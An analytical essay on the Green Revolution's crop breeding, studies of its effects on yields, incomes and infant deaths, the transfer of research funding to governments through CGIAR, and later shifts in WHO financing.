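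IRRI contributed largely by breeding rice on a bigger scale. Gollin and colleagues note that India's national rice program made no more than a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while IRRI averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. One of its first crosses, between a tall Indonesian variety and a short one from Taiwan, produced IR8. Gollin and colleagues date this cross to 1962 in one passage and 1965 in another. The earlier date makes more sense, because the breeders needed several generations of selection before releasing the variety in the mid-1960s.

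In heavily fertilized trials at Los Baños, IR8 produced more than nine tons per hectare, several times the usual Philippine harvest. Farmers rarely matched this, since few could give a field the water and attention a research station could. IR8 also had chalky grain that broke in milling, and insects and disease damaged it badly. Breeders spent the following years fixing these faults.

Short rice could also have come from outside IRRI. Evenson and Gollin mention several semi-dwarf rices that came before IR8, and the University of the Philippines made the cross for another important variety at about the same time. Without IRRI, short rice would probably still have reached Asian farmers, but later or in fewer countries.

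### Seed reaches India and Pakistan

Borlaug took the first semi-dwarf wheat seed to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released varieties from the Mexican program in about 1965. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966. Its grain harvest fell from about 89 million tons in 1964–65 to about 72 million in 1965–66.

India already relied on American wheat, and the shortage made that dependence humiliating. During the 1965 war with Pakistan, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked Indians to skip a meal on Mondays, according to ThePrint's *Hungry India, a nawabi US President, ‘Mexican blood’*. His successor, Indira Gandhi, said after a phone call with President Johnson that she never wanted India "to have to beg for food again". In 1966 India bought 18,000 tons of seed wheat from Mexico.

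The seed did best in the northwest, where officials had already consolidated scattered plots into single holdings and electricity let farmers pump groundwater from private tube wells. Under these conditions, most farmers roughly doubled their yields within a year or two, according to a chapter called *The Green Revolution*. The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a review of a book by the historian Prakash Kumar, adds that Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seed and many farmers who owned their land. *A delayed revolution* (Roy, 2007) also attributes part of the success to state aid that helped farmers in some regions overcome an environmental constraint.

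India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. By then farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. By 1977–78 the area had doubled and made up about two-thirds of all wheat land in those countries.

Once seed was in the country, it could also spread without a large government service. Wheat and rice breed true, so a farmer could save part of the harvest to plant or sell some to a neighbor. Soper's mosquito service, by contrast, needed thousands of inspectors for as long as it ran. The crop program did have to keep funding research, because rust evolves and eventually overcomes the resistance bred into a variety.

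### How much did the new varieties add?

CGIAR commissioned the first broad study of this question. Evenson and Gollin summarized its results for a CGIAR meeting in 2001 and in *Science* in 2003, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. They and their colleagues traced the ancestry of more than 8,000 varieties of 11 food crops. An international center had made the cross for 36 percent of them, and another 22 percent came from a national program's cross but had at least one ancestor from a center. This was a large share given that the centers employed only about 4 percent of the wheat researchers and 3 percent of the maize researchers in developing countries.

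The 2001 paper then used an economic model covering 18 farm products to estimate what 1999 would have looked like in two alternative histories. In the first, crop breeding brought developing countries no gains after 1965. Food prices would have been 35 to 66 percent higher, and the share of young children in those countries who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more children. Rich countries would have limited the harm by producing and exporting more as prices rose.

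The second counterfactual history is more useful for judging the foundations, because it removes only the international centers and lets national programs continue. In it, developing countries would still have had about 60 percent of the gains. On this estimate, the centers account for roughly 40 percent of the Green Revolution's gains, including those from work they did after governments began paying for them.

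The 60 percent figure depends on a guess about how governments would have responded if the centers had not existed. Evenson and Gollin assumed that national programs would have produced 25 to 50 percent more varieties than they did. If the programs would have produced even more, the centers mattered less.

Evenson and Gollin also report a statistical estimate suggesting that access to the centers' breeding material raised national spending on crop breeding by about 15 percent. This suggests that a foundation's spending can encourage a government's rather than replace it. National breeders who could start from IRRI's best lines got more for each dollar, which gave governments a reason to spend more. The county health contracts had required governments to pay a growing share, but nothing required them to spend more on crop breeding.

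### Yields and national income

Gollin and colleagues used a different method, which compares crops instead of simulating a market. Their data cover 90 developing countries. Breeders released the first high-yielding wheat and rice in the 1960s, but most other cereals had to wait until the 1980s and most root crops even longer. If the new varieties mattered, yields of each crop should pull ahead of other crops in the same country after its own release date. In simplified form, the equation is

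$$\ln(yield_{kit}) = \beta_{kj} + \delta \ln(area_{kit}) + \mu_{ik} + \mu_{it} + \epsilon_{kit}$$

Here $k$ is the crop, $i$ the country, $t$ the year, and $j$ the number of years since the first release. As in Bleakley's hookworm equation, $\mu_{ik}$ removes permanent differences and $\mu_{it}$ removes shocks common to all of a country's crops in one year. The area term adjusts for farmers extending a popular crop onto worse land. The coefficient $\beta_{kj}$ then measures the extra yield of crop $k$ after $j$ years.

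To estimate each country's yield gain, they weighted each crop's gain by its share of the country's farm output before the Green Revolution. Suppose new varieties multiply rice yields by 1.5 and cassava yields by 1.1. In a hypothetical country where rice makes up 60 percent of output and cassava the rest, overall yield rises by 34 percent ($0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 1.1 = 1.34$). In another with 10 percent rice and 90 percent cassava, it rises by only 14 percent. Neither country chose its crops because it expected IRRI to succeed, so comparing them is somewhat like running an experiment.

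"Two Blades of Grass" (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that high-yielding crop varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. It estimates that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have lowered income per person in those countries by 17 percent in 2010, with a total income loss of about $83 trillion. It also finds that the new varieties lowered birth rates and tended to reduce the amount of farmland.

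The yield estimate is more secure than the income one. Yields of the affected crops were not already rising faster than those of other crops before the release dates, a test that the hookworm campaign failed in Roodman's reanalysis. But if farmers gave their fertilizer and water to the new wheat, or a government raised the wheat price as the seed arrived, $\beta_{kj}$ includes those effects as well as the seed's. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural research, attributes only 36 percent of Latin America's yield gains to improved varieties and 64 percent to other inputs. That division is a little artificial, because much of the fertilizer would not have paid off on tall wheat.

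The income result also depends on the assumption that wheat and rice countries would otherwise have grown like the rest. Many of them are in Asia, where incomes rose quickly for several reasons. And 17 percent is a large effect for a change in farming. Gollin and colleagues explain it partly by workers leaving farms for more productive jobs in manufacturing, and attribute about a fifth of it to slower population growth. But a study with a similar design found that the new varieties shrank manufacturing and did not raise national income. The effect on income is probably positive, but its size will remain unsettled until somebody reconciles the two studies.

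The ten-year delay is also an assumption. Like the hypothetical health unit that opened five years early, it is a good way to express the value of timing, but nobody has shown that the foundations brought the Green Revolution forward by ten years.

### Infant deaths

von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, asked whether fewer babies died where the new varieties spread. They used surveys in which mothers in 37 countries listed their children's births and deaths, covering about 600,000 children born in rural areas between 1961 and 2000.

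Nobody recorded which villages planted the new seed, so the study estimates it from the local mix of crops. If a district grows half rice and half millet, and the country has planted 60 percent of its rice land and 10 percent of its millet land with new varieties, the study estimates that new varieties cover 35 percent of the district's cropland. It then compares children born in the same place at different times, after removing each country's overall trend.

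The estimates imply that the new varieties lowered infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. That would be between a quarter and a half of the decline in the sample, from 18 percent in the early 1960s to 8 percent in the late 1990s. The table uses the preferred version of the estimates to show how many infant deaths are prevented per 1,000 births when the share of local cropland under new varieties rises by 10 percentage points. A negative number means more deaths, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

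| Region | All infants | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 countries | 6.7* | 10.9* | 2.8 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 14.9* | 21.6* | 10.7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.1 | 6.4* | −2.2 |
| South Asia (Bangladesh, India, Nepal) | 18.5* | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| South Asia plus Cambodia and the Philippines | 2.1 | −6.3 | 10.8 |

The overall effect holds in several checks, including comparisons between siblings. The regional results are much less robust. Adding two countries to the South Asia group nearly eliminates the estimated benefit there. Girls clearly benefited only in countries where their school attendance was closer to boys', which suggests that some families gave the extra food or money to their sons.

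The method is also weakest for wheat, the central crop in this history, because it assumes that places kept growing roughly the same crops. That was true of rice and maize but much less so of wheat.

These limits matter when people turn the estimates into headlines. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* reports that 3 to 6 million infant deaths were averted each year by 2000. That requires the effect to hold for about 120 million births a year, roughly every birth in the developing world, but the study covers only rural mothers who had never moved. Von der Goltz and colleagues also use the worldwide estimate to calculate that infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa would fall by 31 percent if farmers there adopted new varieties as widely as South Asians have. The estimate for sub-Saharan Africa alone implies a fall of about 10 percent, and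 the true effect could be zero.

*The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check from China, using data on about 65,000 rural children born between 1954 and 1987. Better varieties were associated with lower infant mortality, but the difference was only about 0.14 percentage points between areas one standard deviation apart in how well the land suited the crops, compared with an average rate of 6.3 percent. One of the researchers works for CIMMYT, which bred some of the wheat.

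Their history of Chinese breeding may be more informative here than the estimate. China had its first widespread hybrid maize in 1949 and developed more advanced hybrids in the mid-1960s, largely through its own research system. It also borrowed heavily from abroad, and its first CIMMYT-derived wheat arrived through Pakistan in the late 1960s. So a large country could make real progress without a foundation running a program there, though its breeders still found the international material useful.

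### Did the seed avert a famine?

Borlaug's admirers often credit him with saving a billion lives, mainly by preventing mass starvation in India. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone rejects this in *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023). He had already summarized the new historical research in a 2019 post, which GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reprinted as *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019). Stone traces this research to *The Hungry World*, Nick Cullather's 2010 history of American farm policy in Asia.

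Stone argues that India imported wheat because of policy, not because it had too many people to feed. Prime Minister Nehru put heavy industry first, and cheap American grain kept food affordable for factory workers while undercutting Indian farmers. The government also encouraged farmers to grow export crops such as jute. During the drought, reporters looked for starving peasants but found none, and later analysts found little evidence of extra deaths.

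Stone's argument about the famine is stronger, if only because of the dates. India began distributing the new wheat widely in 1967, after the second failed monsoon, so the new seed can't have prevented a famine in 1966. Imported grain fed people through the drought, and then the rain returned.

Stone's larger claim is that the seed produced no additional food. He attributes the wheat boom after 1967 mainly to higher government prices, which led farmers to plant wheat instead of other crops. In the 2019 paper that accompanied his post, growth in total food-grain production fell from 2.8 percent a year to 1.9 percent during the Green Revolution years. In 2023 he wrote that growth had resumed at its earlier rate. Both can't be right for the same years, so the two calculations probably start and end at different points. India's harvest reached about 95 million tons in 1967–68, which was almost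 a third more than in the drought year of 1965–66 but only 6 percent more than in 1964–65, when the harvest was good.

Even if growth in grain production did not speed up, the seed may have kept it from slowing further. Like Roodman on hookworm, Stone looks for a break in a trend and finds none. This reasoning works only if the old trend could have continued without the seed. Production grows at roughly the rate of growth in planted area plus that in yield, and India was running out of new land. According to an essay from IDS, a British development research institute, the expansion of both cropland and irrigation slowed sharply from the early 1960s. India's farmland then stayed at around 140 million hectares for decades, so yields had to rise faster to keep production growing at the same rate.

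This reply works for wheat but not for rice, India's largest crop. According to Stone's paper, growth in rice yields slowed along with growth in the area planted, and a shortage of land can't explain the slower growth in yields. The breeders' own account helps explain it. An Indian study summarized by Evenson and Gollin found that the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35 percent of India's rice land. Later varieties, bred to resist local pests and diseases, raised this to more than 80 percent. India's wheat revolution came in the late 1960s, before its rice revolution.

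Stone concludes that the number of lives saved was "like zero". That goes too far, because children can die of hunger even when there is no famine. Poor nutrition makes ordinary infections more dangerous, and the evidence on infant deaths, despite its problems, suggests that better harvests prevented many such deaths over several decades. But that evidence doesn't support the figure of a billion lives saved, and neither side has a study that does.

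### Who gained, and the damage to land and water

Evenson and Gollin found that consumers generally gained because food became cheaper, while farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Suppose a ton of wheat costs $100 to grow and sells for $120. New seed cuts the cost to $70 for farmers who can use it, and the larger harvest pushes the price down to $100. Their profit rises from $20 to $30 a ton. A farmer whose dry land doesn't suit the seed still spends $100 a ton and now makes no profit.

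This happened to entire regions. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa fared particularly badly, according to Mantell (2003), reporting on the *Science* paper. Breeders there had tried to save time in the 1960s and 1970s by importing varieties from Asia and Latin America. Most of these did poorly, and suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s.

Fertilizer is Stone's strongest environmental point. Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertilizer for every ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980, so India replaced some of its imported wheat with imported fertilizer. Stone notes that the American wheat had been almost free. This leaves out the political disadvantages of relying on it, which Gandhi complained about after her call with Johnson. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors modern farming, argues that India adopted the new methods to escape dependence on American food.

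The chemicals also did direct harm. IGC's *The Unintended Child Health Consequences of the Green Revolution in India* reports that when fertilizer chemicals contaminated the water during a mother's first month of pregnancy, her baby was more likely to die within a month of birth. The estimates by von der Goltz and colleagues should already include some of this harm, since they measure the net effect where the crops grew, but they would miss deaths farther downstream. Heavy pumping from tube wells has also drained groundwater in Punjab faster than rain can replace it.

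Evenson and Gollin answer that critics rarely say how else developing countries could have fed so many more people with less damage. Without higher yields, farmers would have plowed up more forest and grassland. This is a good defense of raising yields, but a poor one of the subsidies that governments chose to add, which made fertilizer and electricity for pumps so cheap that farmers had little reason to use less.

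### What donors could know in 1969

When the heads of aid agencies met at Bellagio in April 1969, they had good evidence on the narrow question of whether the new crop varieties could raise yields. Mexican wheat yields had been rising for well over a decade, IR8 had done very well in trials, and Indian and Pakistani farmers were risking their own land and money on the new wheat. Farmers don't keep planting a seed that loses them money, so their choices gave donors evidence of benefit that the hookworm commission's counts of treated patients could not.

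No one in the room could have known whether the new varieties would make countries richer or keep more infants alive. Studies of these effects came 30 to 50 years later and needed data that did not yet exist. The losses were equally hard to see, because African farmers had barely tried the imported varieties that would disappoint them and Punjab's wells were still new.

The donors also had little evidence about the crops they would soon be asked to support. Breeders had succeeded quickly with wheat and rice partly because scientists in rich countries had spent decades improving them. Nobody had done comparable work on cassava or millet. The centers in Nigeria and Colombia, which took on several of the harder crops, were two years old in 1969 and had yet to show that the method would work for those crops.

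## How donor governments took over the research bill through CGIAR

By 1967 the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had set up four international centers, and within three years they could no longer pay for them alone. Each foundation was spending $3 million a year on the centers and had reached its limit, according to the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations' *Summary of (Bellagio IV) Conference of Heads of Assistance Agencies* (1970). The centers' core budgets for regular research and training came to about $10 million for 1971, so the foundations were covering up to 60 percent.

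The bill was also about to grow, because the centers in Nigeria and Colombia were still hiring and costs were rising everywhere. By 1975 the four centers were expected to need about $16 million a year, $6 million more than the funding in sight. The Ford Foundation's *Estimated Financial Needs of IRRI, CIMMYT, IITA, and CIAT* (1970) sets out the five-year projections by the centers' directors on which this forecast was based. The directors had an obvious reason to estimate high, but the other donors accepted the figure.

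For governments, $6 million was a small sum. The World Bank, a lender owned by its member governments, was lending about $600 million a year for agriculture at the time, based on the five-year total in Özgediz (2012), *The CGIAR at 40*. The centers had become too expensive for two foundations but were still cheap for a large aid agency, which made a transfer much easier to arrange.

### From Bellagio to Washington

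Sixteen senior officials of aid agencies and eight experts on food production met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa in Bellagio on April 23–25, 1969. *Bellagio 1969*, an essay by the agricultural economist Lowell Hardin, credits the idea for the meeting to Sterling Wortman, a foundation scientist. George Harrar, the foundation's president, wanted to persuade the agencies that research was a better answer to hunger than food shipments.

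Hardin, who attended as one of the experts, recalled that they reported returns of more than 50 percent on investment in rice research. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, replied that if the centers could produce returns like that, he would help raise the money they needed. John Hannah, the head of USAID, suggested that the United States might add a dollar for every three from other donors. The exact words are uncertain, because Hardin published this account almost 40 years later and nobody had kept a formal record of the meeting. But both men did roughly what he says they promised.

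On October 30, 1969, McNamara wrote to the heads of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Development Programme (UNDP). He proposed that their three agencies organize long-term funding for the four centers and for some new ones. The agencies would raise the money but not design or manage the research. He expected governments and foundations to provide most of the funding.

Agricultural specialists from the aid agencies returned to Bellagio in February 1970 to work out which research was missing. They made a table of crops and regions, marked the greatest needs with plus signs, and singled out sorghum, legumes, tropical root crops, livestock and water management. According to the World Bank's *Meeting on January 14-15, 1971 to Organize Long-Term Support*, the compilers described the table as a rough "cocktail session" outline and warned readers to use it with great caution.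 The table was a thin basis for a worldwide research program, but the specialists also recommended feasibility studies before anyone built a new center.

The heads of the agencies met again that April. USAID agreed to cover the four centers' deficit for the year, which was only $225,000. McNamara was asking governments to finance a much larger program than the one the foundations could no longer afford. According to CGIAR's founding documents, he estimated that it would cost about $44 million a year by 1975, including $10 million to build one new center each year. That was nearly three times what the existing centers expected to need.

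Of the governments that hesitated, France and West Germany had the strongest reservations. By October 1970 they had agreed only not to object to a preliminary meeting, which they would attend without committing to join.

The foundations were bargaining too. At the fourth meeting of the series, in New York in December 1970, they said they could help establish new centers only if other donors took over part of their existing financial commitments. But they were willing to go on helping to manage the four centers they already had.

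McNamara's preliminary meeting took place at the World Bank in January 1971. Besides the Bank, FAO and UNDP, only six delegations were ready to join: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada's International Development Research Centre, and the Ford, Rockefeller and Kellogg Foundations. By the first formal meeting, on May 19, eight more had agreed to join, including France and West Germany, so CGIAR began with 17 members.

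### What the UN agencies got

FAO and UNDP accepted McNamara's proposal in principle, but the agencies and prospective donors then argued over whether the World Bank or FAO should lead the new group. FAO was the UN's agriculture agency and already ran its own programs, so a donors' group based at the World Bank could easily take over part of its role. The agencies and donors also debated whether the three sponsors should form an executive committee and whether donors should pool their money.

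The settlement gave the Bank more power than FAO. The Bank supplied the group's chairman and secretary, while FAO provided a secretariat in Rome for a committee of scientific advisers. A similar dispute followed over an international program to conserve seeds and other plant material. FAO could have run the program as an extension of its existing work, but it finally agreed that the program would belong to CGIAR and have its offices at FAO headquarters.

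UNDP, primarily a funding agency, became one of the group's larger donors and had given $23.9 million by 1980. FAO contributed expertise and office space and was not among the ten largest donors. This put FAO at a disadvantage, because each member's influence in the group depended heavily on what it paid.

### A group without a treaty

McNamara had suggested a "consortium" or an international research fund. The founders chose "consultative group" because it implied less of a commitment. CGIAR had no treaty, and its members decided by consensus. Each donor chose which centers to support and how much to give, and paid them directly rather than through a common fund.

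This made joining easy. A government interested in African livestock could fund that work and leave rice to others, and it could stop paying without breaking a treaty. But the same freedom let any member hold back in the hope that the rest would pay, a common problem with shared projects.

Hannah's offer reduced this problem. The United States would provide up to 25 percent of the total, so every $3 million from other donors could bring in another $1 million. If the United States was giving its full quarter, a $3 million cut by another member could lose the centers $4 million. Other governments could therefore change the total by more than the amount they added or withdrew themselves.

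The arrangement set no date for the donors to stop paying, unlike the Rockefeller Foundation's declining-share contracts for health services. The US contribution could grow as long as other countries' contributions did. Dana Dalrymple, an agricultural economist at USAID, recalled that a worried budget officer asked whether a maximum of $50 million a year would be enough, and Dalrymple said that it should be.

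Most donor representatives were not scientists, so they relied on a Technical Advisory Committee to tell them what was worth funding. Under the World Bank's 1970 draft plan, the group would nominate technical representatives to the committee, and a few outside experts would help on particular problems. In the final design, the committee's members were scientists appointed as individuals, half of them from developing countries.

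Some of the advisers already had ties to the people they advised. The committee's first chairman, the Australian economist John Crawford, was also an adviser to McNamara. Another member was Harrar, whose foundation had helped create all four of the centers whose work the committee would judge. Still, the committee was able to turn proposals down. Between 1971 and 1976 it considered aquaculture eleven times, vegetables nine times and water buffalo seven times. An existing vegetable center in Asia received only associate status, and a fisheries center did not join CGIAR until 1992.

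Each center kept its own director and an international board, so a donor could withhold money but could not tell a breeder which plants to cross. Donors did insist on changes to the boards. When a new potato center in Peru applied to join, its board had only Peruvian and American members. The center changed its rules to admit three board members nominated by CGIAR, and this later became normal at the other centers.

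The research was meant to benefit farmers in poor countries, but their governments had little part in the planning. The 15 countries invited to the January 1971 meeting were all wealthy. Under the final design, five governments became members for two-year terms to represent developing regions. They could speak at meetings, but the donors still made the decisions about money.

### Who paid in the 1970s

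CGIAR's funding rose from $21 million in 1972 to $141 million in 1980. Adjusted for inflation, spending grew 14.3 percent a year between 1971 and 1982, according to Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST*. The number of centers rose from four to 13 and the number of donors from 17 to 29.

The table shows how far the foundations' share fell, using figures from Özgediz and the record of the December 1970 meeting. The total for 1972–1980 is an estimate that assumes steady growth between the first year and the last.

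| Period | Total funding | From Ford and Rockefeller | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | About $10 million (core budgets of four centers) | $6 million | Up to 60% |
| 1972–1980 | About $590 million | $44.4 million | About 8% |
| 1981–1990 | At least $1.4 billion | Neither was among the ten largest donors | Not calculated |

The United States gave the most in the first decade, $134.7 million. This was about 23 percent of the estimated total, which fits Hannah's promise. The World Bank came second with $54.9 million, followed by Canada and then West Germany, which had been so reluctant in 1970. The Bank normally made loans, so its support for CGIAR was unusual. According to a later review of the Bank's grants, its first contribution to CGIAR, in 1972, was also its first substantial grant apart from transfers to IDA, its fund for the poorest countries. The Bank's staff had needed to convince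 its board that research deserved a share of the Bank's net income.

The foundations' contributions fell much more slowly than their share of the funding. Together they gave an average of about $5 million a year over the decade, compared with $6 million before CGIAR began. Prices roughly doubled in those years, so their contributions fell further in real terms. Governments mostly paid for the program's growth, from $10 million a year to 14 times as much by 1980, rather than replacing the foundations' money. A donor hoping to withdraw completely might be disappointed by this, but one hoping to see its idea expand would be pleased.

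The two foundations also kept much of the work. CGIAR asked the Ford Foundation to set up its first new center, for dryland crops in India, and the Rockefeller Foundation established a laboratory for animal diseases in Kenya in 1973. The informal discussions also continued. The Bellagio Group's *Conference on International Agricultural Development* (1972) took place a year after CGIAR's founding, and the two foundations and Canada's research center went on sponsoring the series. The new donors had joined an existing network of people as well as taking on the funding of four institutes.

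### Why governments agreed

Many historians see the Cold War as a motive for the decision. William Gaud made this connection in 1968, when he contrasted the Green Revolution with "a violent Red Revolution like that of the Soviets" (quoted by the STEPS Centre). In *The Hungry World*, Nick Cullather treats American farm policy in Asia as part of the Cold War, with better harvests meant to keep peasants from turning to communism. In *Past, Present, and Future Histories of CGIAR*, Lorek and Curry find such accounts persuasive for the older centers in Mexico and the Philippines, and add that the favored techniques also suited international agribusiness.

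This explains American support for the first centers quite well, but it is less convincing for CGIAR, which had a broader membership. Sweden was neutral in the Cold War and joined at the start, while France and West Germany, both American allies, were the most doubtful. Lorek and Curry place CGIAR's founding in a period when tension between the superpowers was easing and enthusiasm for international aid was growing. They also note that historians have written much less about the years after 1970 than about the original breeding programs, so the motives of the smaller donors remain poorly understood.

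High food prices cannot explain the founding either, because they came later. In 1969 some officials worried about gluts of wheat and rice. The specialists who met in February 1970 thought local surpluses might soon lower farm prices in some countries, although they expected population growth to matter more in the long run. Grain prices soared between 1972 and 1974. That probably helped CGIAR expand so quickly, as did McNamara's decision in 1973 to direct more of the Bank's lending to small farmers.

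The simplest motive was confidence in the new crop varieties. IRRI's and CIMMYT's varieties had produced visible results in Asian fields, and Norman Borlaug had won his Nobel Prize seven months before CGIAR's founding meeting. By funding new centers, governments could hope to repeat that success with other crops for a very small part of their budgets.

Donors could also agree on research more easily than on the alternatives. The people at Bellagio knew that the new varieties could widen the gap between small farmers and large landowners, and that intensive farming could exhaust soil and water. According to Hardin, they decided that the world's need for food outweighed these risks. Rice breeding required only a research station and the host government's permission, while land reform would have addressed inequality more directly but set donors against powerful people in the countries they were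 trying to help.

None of these motives excludes the others. An American official could want to contain communism and also believe that IRRI was a good investment. But officials with very different politics could all use the promise of high returns to defend the spending at home, which mattered because the group depended on 17 separate decisions to join.

### How good an investment was it?

The return of more than 50 percent that impressed McNamara is easy to misread, because projects of very different value can have the same rate of return. Economists usually calculate such a figure as an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's future benefits would be worth exactly what it cost.

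Suppose a breeding project costs $1 million and raises the value of harvests by $500,000 a year forever, starting next year. Its rate of return is 50 percent. If we discount future benefits by 5 percent a year, because people prefer money sooner, the extra harvests are worth $10 million today, ten times the cost. A second project also costs $1 million, but its only benefit is $57.7 million after ten years. Its rate of return is also 50 percent, but at the same discount rate that benefit is worth about 35 times the cost. A donor therefore learns more from the ratio of benefits to costs than from the rate of return alone.

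Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, put that ratio at roughly 10 to 1 for CGIAR's first half century. They reviewed many earlier studies that had estimated the returns on particular lines of research. Pooling studies reduces the risk of relying on one unusually successful variety, but the result still depends on the quality of the studies and on which research economists chose to examine. Economists have more reason to study a wheat that spread across Asia than a cassava that farmers ignored. If the literature leaves out the failures, the average will be too high unless the benefits of the successes are compared with all of CGIAR's spending.

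That last comparison can work, because if a few successes produced more than the entire program cost, the program paid for itself even if everything else failed. Özgediz makes this kind of argument when he says that rice research in Asia produces benefits each year equal to the $11 billion that donors had spent on CGIAR in 40 years. He worked within CGIAR for 27 years and wrote his history at its invitation, so he is not a neutral judge, but the form of his argument is sound.

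It is harder to work out how much of the gain to credit to CGIAR. A rice variety might have one parent from IRRI and another from an Indian program, and Indian staff would have tested it and supplied the seed. A study that credits the whole gain to the center will greatly overstate the return to CGIAR's donors. Evenson and Gollin estimate that developing countries would have had about 60 percent of the gains without the centers. If a study counted all of the gains and found a ratio of 10 to 1, removing that 60 percent would leave 4 to 1, which would still be an excellent investment. Most return studies also leave out polluted water and depleted wells, which would lower the ratio further by an amount nobody has measured reliably.

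The average return across the network is also a poor guide to what the next center will return. Most of the centers that donors added in the 1970s worked on subjects other than wheat and rice, such as livestock, dryland crops and potatoes. Their returns might have been far lower even if the network's average was high.

The returns also did not go to the governments that funded the research. Even if the benefits were ten times the cost, a donor's finance ministry received no revenue from them, and it could cut its contribution without its own voters paying more for food.

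## What happened to the funding after governments took over

Governments have paid for the WHO since 1948 and for most of CGIAR's budget since the 1970s, so in that sense both arrangements lasted. But governments became less willing to give money without conditions, and a private foundation is again among each organization's largest donors.

### Dues and earmarked money at the WHO

The WHO has two main kinds of income. Member states owe dues, known as assessed contributions, which depend mainly on a country's wealth. For 2022–23 the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize $9,970. Governments, foundations and companies can also make voluntary contributions. The WHO decides how to spend the dues, but donors earmark most voluntary money for a purpose they name, and the WHO can't move it. Dues provided three-quarters of the WHO's revenue in the 1970s, according to Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer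 (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*

Member states then froze the dues in two stages (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018, *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*). Under the "zero real growth" policy of the early 1980s, dues could rise only with inflation and exchange rates. In 1993 member states chose "zero nominal growth", which removed those adjustments too. At 3 percent inflation, a payment fixed at $100 is worth about $55 after 20 years.

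Birn and Richter blame the freeze partly on the economic troubles of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which left many countries unable to pay, and partly on American hostility to international regulation. In 1986 the Reagan administration withheld its WHO dues in protest at the agency's work on medicines and infant foods.

| Period | Dues as a share of WHO funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | About 75% | Iwunna and colleagues |
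| 1990 | 46% | Reddy and colleagues |
| 2010–11 | 25% | Iwunna and colleagues |
| 2016–17 | 21% | Reddy and colleagues |
| 2020–21 | 12% | Iwunna and colleagues |

Dues had fallen below half of WHO's funding by 1990, so the stricter freeze of 1993 made an existing problem worse. For 2020–21, WHO puts the share at 16 percent because it compares dues with the $5.8 billion budget that members approved, while Iwunna and colleagues compare them with the $8 billion that eventually came in. Donors had added about $2.2 billion during the Covid-19 pandemic, but none of it went to WHO's core programs, so it gave WHO no more freedom to choose its work.

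The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, written just before the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, gives more recent figures. It puts dues at 17 percent of a total it doesn't specify, and reports that donors had tightly earmarked 91 percent of voluntary contributions.

Governments have often preferred voluntary contributions to higher dues. The United States argued for more voluntary funding, and Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, found it hard to persuade parliaments and the public to accept higher dues. Iwunna and colleagues cite interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff suggesting that donors want concrete, measurable results. The hookworm commission counted doses of thymol for similar reasons.

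Earmarking also creates a lot of paperwork. In 2021 the WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions to its program budget. Earmarking can leave an organization short of money even when its budget looks fully funded. By March 2025 the WHO had raised or expected 96 percent of the money for its core programs, according to its *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). It still couldn't pay for all its existing staff positions, because members had paid less of their dues and donors had earmarked much of the rest.

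### The Gates Foundation becomes a leading donor

Bill and Melinda Gates set up their foundation in 2000. By 2024 it had made 640 grants to the WHO totaling $5.5 billion, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, a summary of a 2025 study. Between 2010 and 2023 it provided 9.5 percent of the WHO's revenue, second only to the United States.

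The foundation had clear preferences. The table shows where its money went. The categories overlap, since polio work includes vaccination.

| Purpose | Gates grants to the WHO, 2000–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | Over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Vaccines and related projects | $2.9 billion | Over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
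| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Funders favored diseases with a known remedy, as Rose had, but very little of this money went directly to health systems, his larger aim.

The Gates Foundation also influences the WHO through other donors. *Global partnerships in combating tropical diseases* (Ogieuhi, Ajekiigbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022–23 the foundation gave the WHO $689 million, and Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poor countries, gave another $500 million. The foundation helped to found Gavi and still funds it, so counting only direct grants understates the foundation's importance. But not all of Gavi's money should be counted as the foundation's, because governments fund Gavi too.

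### The United States leaves the WHO

In January 2025 the US government announced that it would leave the WHO a year later. It had contributed $1.284 billion in 2022–23, about a fifth of the budget. Only $219.3 million of that was dues, so the United States could have stopped about five-sixths of its support at any time without breaking an obligation. When it announced its exit, it also had not paid $260 million in dues for 2024–25, according to Devex's *WHA78 special edition*.

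The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025) attributes the cut to a wider financial crisis that the US withdrawal made worse. The budget for Africa fell less, by 14 percent, from $1.326 billion to $1.139 billion.

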